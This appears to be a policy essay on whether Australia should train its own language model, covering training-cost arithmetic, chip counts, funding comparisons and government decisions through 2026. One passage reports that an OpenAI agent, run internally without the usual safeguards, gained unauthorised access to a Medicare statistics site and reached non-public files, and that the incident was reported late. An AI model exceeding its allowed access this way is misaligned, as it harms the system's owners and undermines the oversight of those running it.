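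Building a model closer to home doesn't guarantee that it will have the right values. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested four models from Mistral, a company based in France, Estonia's ally in the European Union. They recognised Russian propaganda less than 40% of the time, well behind other leading models (ASPI), and sometimes cited pro-Russian sources that were under sanctions. Australia could write similar tests for its own history, laws and elections and apply them to any model it was considering. The tests would be useful whoever built the model, and they would force Australians to decide which values it should have, which they don't all agree on.

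The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests, we must invest* suggests a more practical meaning of "Australian". It calls for the country to build specialised models to fight bushfires, improve health and protect the Great Barrier Reef, because nobody else will. Australian data would clearly matter for these models. Some might be small scientific models that Australians could train from scratch at modest cost, and others could be adapted from foreign models.

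### Influence and regulation

Van den Hengel doubts that regulation can substitute for building AI. He told the Senate committee in July 2024 that Australia's "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made it slow to adopt AI, and that the country's opinion of AI was "almost entirely irrelevant" because it wasn't an active player (University of Adelaide). At the Gillard lecture he conceded that Australia could put up guardrails, but said that because "we are a very small market", it could gain control only by building its own AI.

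Van den Hengel has a point about foreign developers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers may not redesign its model for Australia, and could leave the country if the rules cost it too much. But a government can also regulate the people who use AI, and the size of the market matters much less there. In April 2026 the regulator of Australia's banks, insurers and retirement funds threatened action against firms with poor controls, after a review found that some relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers (Bloomberg Government, *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls*, 2026). That regulator and ASIC, which regulates companies and markets, then held nine meetings on the risks of frontier AI, with more than 600 attendees from across the financial system (ASIC, 2026). Australian banks can't ignore these regulators, so an AI company that wants a bank's business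 has to help it satisfy them.

A sovereign model is also unlikely to bring Australia much influence. OpenAI has little reason to change its plans because Australia has trained something weaker. Britain gained a say by becoming very good at testing other people's models. The Economist calls its AI Security Institute the world's leading body for this work, and Anthropic had the institute test Fable's safeguards before releasing the model. Yet the institute lost access in June along with everyone else. Its expertise didn't protect Britain from that decision in Washington, and owning a weaker model wouldn't have reversed it.

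Australia may have more influence than van den Hengel allows. The Tech Policy Design Institute assessed the country's AI capabilities and, according to ASPI, counted shaping international norms among Australia's strengths. It also found gaps in regulatory oversight, which suggests that Australia hasn't yet tried very hard to use the rules he dismisses.

Australia can both regulate AI and invest in it. The Australian Academy of Science supported mandatory guardrails and an economy-wide AI law in 2024, and in 2026 it also called for investment in sovereign capability. Its president, Sam Berkovic, said Australians want assurance that AI will be used safely. If so, good rules might encourage people who distrust AI to adopt it. Van den Hengel may still be right that politicians have given too much attention to risk and too little money to research, but they could correct that without abandoning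 regulation.

An incident that the government disclosed in September 2026 shows why rules matter even to a country with its own model. In June, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards gained unauthorised access to a public statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached some non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have accessed personal information. He told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" to report the incident (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

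An Australian LLM would not have prevented this. The agent came from outside the government's systems and exploited a website weakness that would have existed whichever model Australians used. The government needed better security and an earlier warning. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A law could set a deadline for companies to report such incidents, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Australian engineers with a powerful model might have found the weakness before OpenAI's agent did, but they could have used a foreign model.

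## Whether Australia could build a model, and what its governments chose

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its supposedly cheap rival to the best American models, van den Hengel thought the price of training a model had just collapsed. He told Information Age that Australia was "not too late to the party" and could build its own model. He also said it could become a global hub for processing information "because the chips don't matter anymore". He was largely right that Australia could afford to train a model, but wrong that chips no longer mattered.

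### What DeepSeek spent

In its technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, DeepSeek gave the figure that startled investors, a training cost of about US$5.6 million. The company calculated this from 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of US$2 an hour. It covered only the final training run and left out wages, earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another US$294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and the hedge fund behind it had spent well over US$1 billion on servers.

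DeepSeek published its methods, so an Australian team could copy the final training run without repeating every experiment. But if the aim is to train people, the experiments are the most important part of the work.

DeepSeek also needed chips, and trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Efficient methods let a developer get more from each chip, but developers with more chips can use them too. Within weeks of van den Hengel's interview, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had announced plans to spend more than US$300 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. In August 2026 Merchant was still warning that a shortage of compute might lead American companies to serve larger markets before Australia.

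Van den Hengel may only have meant that a country no longer needed the most or the newest chips, which is easier to defend. But his idea of a global hub still depends on chips, because data centres are full of them. His prediction of a hub has held up fairly well. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) reports company plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than A$100 billion. Foreign companies will own much of what they build, and none of it requires an Australian model.

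### What 256 chips could train

Suppose an Australian team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

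In September 2025 a new company, Sovereign Australia AI, ordered 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. It also advertises twice that speed, but only for calculations that skip certain zeros, which developers rarely use in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a team might get 40% of the rated speed. At that rate the 256 chips would finish the training run in about 90 days. At a rental price of US$4 per chip per hour, the run would cost about US$2.2 million, or A$3–4 million.

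The table compares this run with three others. The total for V3 comes from the same formula, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

| Model | Training operations | Time on 256 B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Example with 30 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5½ months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 3 years |
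| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 70 years |

The leading developers no longer publish these totals, but the frontier models of late 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4. The order is therefore big enough to repeat DeepSeek's final training run but far too small to train a frontier model. The example model would probably be worse than some that Australians can download for free. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba released its Qwen3 models, which it had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. One of them is about the same size as the example model.

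Sovereign Australia AI said it would build models of a size "on par with many foreign frontier models", according to Pollock. That is possible even with 256 chips, because a model can have a huge number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. But the total number of parameters is a poor measure of quality, and co-founder Troy Neilson said the company wasn't trying to compete directly with ChatGPT.

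The company also set aside at least A$10 million for copyrighted material, about three times the computing cost in the example, so chips may not be the largest expense for a developer that wants to pay for its text. When it launched, the company had ordered chips and planned two models, Ginan and Australis, but had not finished a model. It promised to release Ginan for free public use.

Kangaroo LLM, the volunteer project that van den Hengel considered too small, had gone months without a substantial update by January 2025, and it didn't answer Information Age's request for comment. Other Australian organisations had built narrower systems by then, including LLMs trained on legal documents, and the public broadcaster, the ABC, was developing one for internal use.

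### How far short the funding is

At the Gillard lecture in October 2025, van den Hengel said Australia was "many orders of magnitude short" on investment. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Whether he was right depends on the comparison. In the *National AI Plan*, published that December, the government counted more than A$460 million in existing funding for AI and related initiatives. Here is how that compares with commitments in three other countries' budgets, at rough exchange rates:

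| Country | Public commitment | In Australian dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Existing funding, over several years | A$460 million | A$17 |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion package, 2024 | A$2.6 billion | A$65 |
| Singapore | S$1 billion over five years, from 2024 | A$1.1 billion | A$190 |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for 2026 alone | A$10 billion | A$200 |

Canada's package is nearly six times Australia's total, and most of it is for compute. Singapore has committed about two and a half times as much as Australia, with less than a quarter of the population. South Korea's figure is more than 20 times Australia's and covers a single year. Governments count AI funding differently, however. Australia's total leaves out A$1 billion that its National Reconstruction Fund can invest in critical technologies, including AI. Adding that would put Australia ahead of Singapore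 in total, though not per person.

"Many orders of magnitude" is closer to the truth if van den Hengel meant American companies. Four of them planned to spend US$300 billion in 2025, about a thousand times Australia's A$460 million, or three orders of magnitude. Amazon alone has announced A$20 billion for data centres in Australia. But these companies are investing to serve customers around the world, and van den Hengel told the same audience that Australia didn't have to replicate the American system.

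A better comparison is with the cost of the project he wants. According to InnovationAus, experts told the Senate inquiry in 2024 that Australia could develop a sovereign AI capability for around A$100 million in compute. At the rent assumed above, that would pay for nearly 30 runs like the example, or one run with more than twice the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It is less than a quarter of the A$460 million, but A$362 million of the larger sum is research grants for many purposes, so the government would have to find new money or take it from other researchers. Australia could afford to train a model, but its government has so far preferred to spend the money on other things.

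### The case for managed dependence

The most serious argument against a national model comes from two writers associated with the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. Both oppose trying to build frontier AI in Australia, though neither was responding specifically to van den Hengel.

In a July 2026 article, Olivia Shen cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. She writes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but none has produced a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones. This gap matters most in national security, where people use AI to find malicious software or support troops. She wants Australia to focus on influencing how the United States shares its models with allies.

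Merchant develops this into a strategy called managed dependence. By one estimate, a frontier effort might cost US$500 billion, which is so much more than Shen's figure that it presumably covers far more than a single training run. Merchant also considers a proposal to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". ATSE's *Made in Australia*, which argues for publicly owned AI, uses that term for facilities that combine powerful computers and data storage near research institutions. Merchant thinks even A$5 billion would buy only a model behind the frontier, which would be of little use because it would be too weak to replace the best models if Washington cut off access, and importing would be cheaper if it didn't.

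Merchant therefore wants Australia to bargain for access to the same models that Americans can use at home, and for enough American-run computing in Australia to use them for sensitive work. Australia would negotiate with the US government, the AI companies and the data-centre providers. In return, it could offer gallium (a metal used in some chips), land and energy for training American models, and expertise in testing AI for national security risks. Each agreement would give the United States more to lose by cutting Australia off.

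Merchant concedes that none of these assets yet gives Australia the bargaining power it needs. Even if they did, the strategy would depend on the United States keeping its promises in a crisis, when it would have the most reason to break them. In June 2026, the United States cut off every foreign country, including its closest allies.

Van den Hengel would answer that the aim is to develop skills rather than to match frontier models. This deals with Merchant's dilemma and most of Shen's argument about cost, because a training run for that purpose could cost a few million dollars instead of a billion. Shen lists national AI skills among the "worthwhile goals" that other countries' spending has served, and Merchant thinks a government can correct a shortage of talent more easily than a shortage of compute or capital.

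The answer doesn't address the security argument that a weaker model fails against a rival's stronger one. Merchant also challenges van den Hengel's idea that skilled people could pivot to "whatever the next thing is". If someone finds a new way to build AI, the countries with the most compute, talent and money will probably benefit most from it too. Australian engineers might understand the new method quickly but lack the machines to use it.

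Singapore, a small country, has pretrained a language model for far less than A$5 billion. It put S$70 million into a national LLM programme, whose engineers pretrained the first SEA-LION models from scratch with up to 7 billion parameters. For later versions, they started from foreign open-weight models and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages. Van den Hengel could say that the early models taught the engineers what they needed to know, though a sceptic could say that they might have started from foreign models in the first place.

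### What governments decided

No Australian inquiry or federal plan has committed the country to a national LLM. In South Australia, van den Hengel's state, a parliamentary inquiry led by Michael Brown, a Labor politician and former programmer, backed developing sovereign AI capability (InnovationAus' *Inquiry urges SA govt to build sovereign AI capability*). CSIRO's March 2024 report on foundation models made no specific policy recommendations, but its co-author Stefan Hajkowicz said Australia should seriously consider building sovereign capability, according to How's *CSIRO argues the case for local AI foundation models*.

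In November 2024, the Senate committee that had heard van den Hengel in July recommended more help for Australian AI companies but didn't back calls for the government to take a direct part in building a sovereign general-purpose model, according to Brookes in *Senate calls for sweeping AI Act after clash with tech giants*. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) also called for a new law on high-risk AI that explicitly covered LLMs, presumably including any built in Australia.

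In the *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government was "considering the role of Australian-developed models", which it thought might reflect local culture and language, support innovation and reduce risks to data. The plan offered no money for one. It said Australia's advantage lay in specialised products for fields such as health care, farming and mining, a position much closer to Telstra's than to van den Hengel's.

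The Australian Government (2026) finally replied to the Senate committee in March 2026. It grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and did not promise a national model. It pointed to a funding round for partnerships between companies and researchers, and to GovAI, a service on which public servants can develop their own AI tools. The government calls GovAI sovereign, but Merchant notes that it runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon will also operate the A$2 billion computing platform for the country's top-secret data.

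After the June suspension, the government gave AI more attention. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his department and announced mandatory Australian standards. On 20 August, parliament created a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

At one of its hearings in September, officials wanted American companies to train frontier models in Australia "as a matter of urgency", which van den Hengel had not proposed, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, said her agency already had the most advanced models available but depended entirely on a digital connection to the United States. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, didn't want foreign-based technology that somebody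 could "have a bad day and turn off".

Van den Hengel could have made Crozier's argument. But training American models in Australia would not solve the problem, because their developers would still have to obey American law. The plan makes more sense as a way to gain skills. Helen Wilson of the industry department said it could bring talented Australians home, and they would learn to train much better models than Australia could pay for. But a foreign company would employ them and could move the work elsewhere.

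Copyright law is an obstacle to training a model in Australia. Officials said it was the AI companies' main concern, and the government was considering letting them use Australian works if they struck deals with enough of the owners. Many creators object because those deals might leave some of them out. A local developer would face the same law, which may be why Sovereign Australia AI budgeted from the start to pay for its training text.

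In October the committee questioned representatives of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026)), as well as local firms that wanted the federal government to build domestic capability. In early advice to Albanese on 12 October, the committee recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave Australian security agencies early access to them, and that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report on safety (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

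The government's next decision came on 10 November, when Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The new law will test van den Hengel's doubts about regulating foreign developers.

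The joint committee's final report came later in November and made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). The committee supports training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, and wants some computing capacity reserved for domestic use (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). There is no evidence that van den Hengel influenced the report, and many others had asked for local compute.

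Reserved capacity could still give van den Hengel much of what he wants. The 256 chips in the example would be 1% of a data centre with 25,600, and a university team could pretrain a model with three months on them. The government would have to choose between giving researchers that much time and sharing the capacity among companies that mostly want to run and fine-tune models from abroad.
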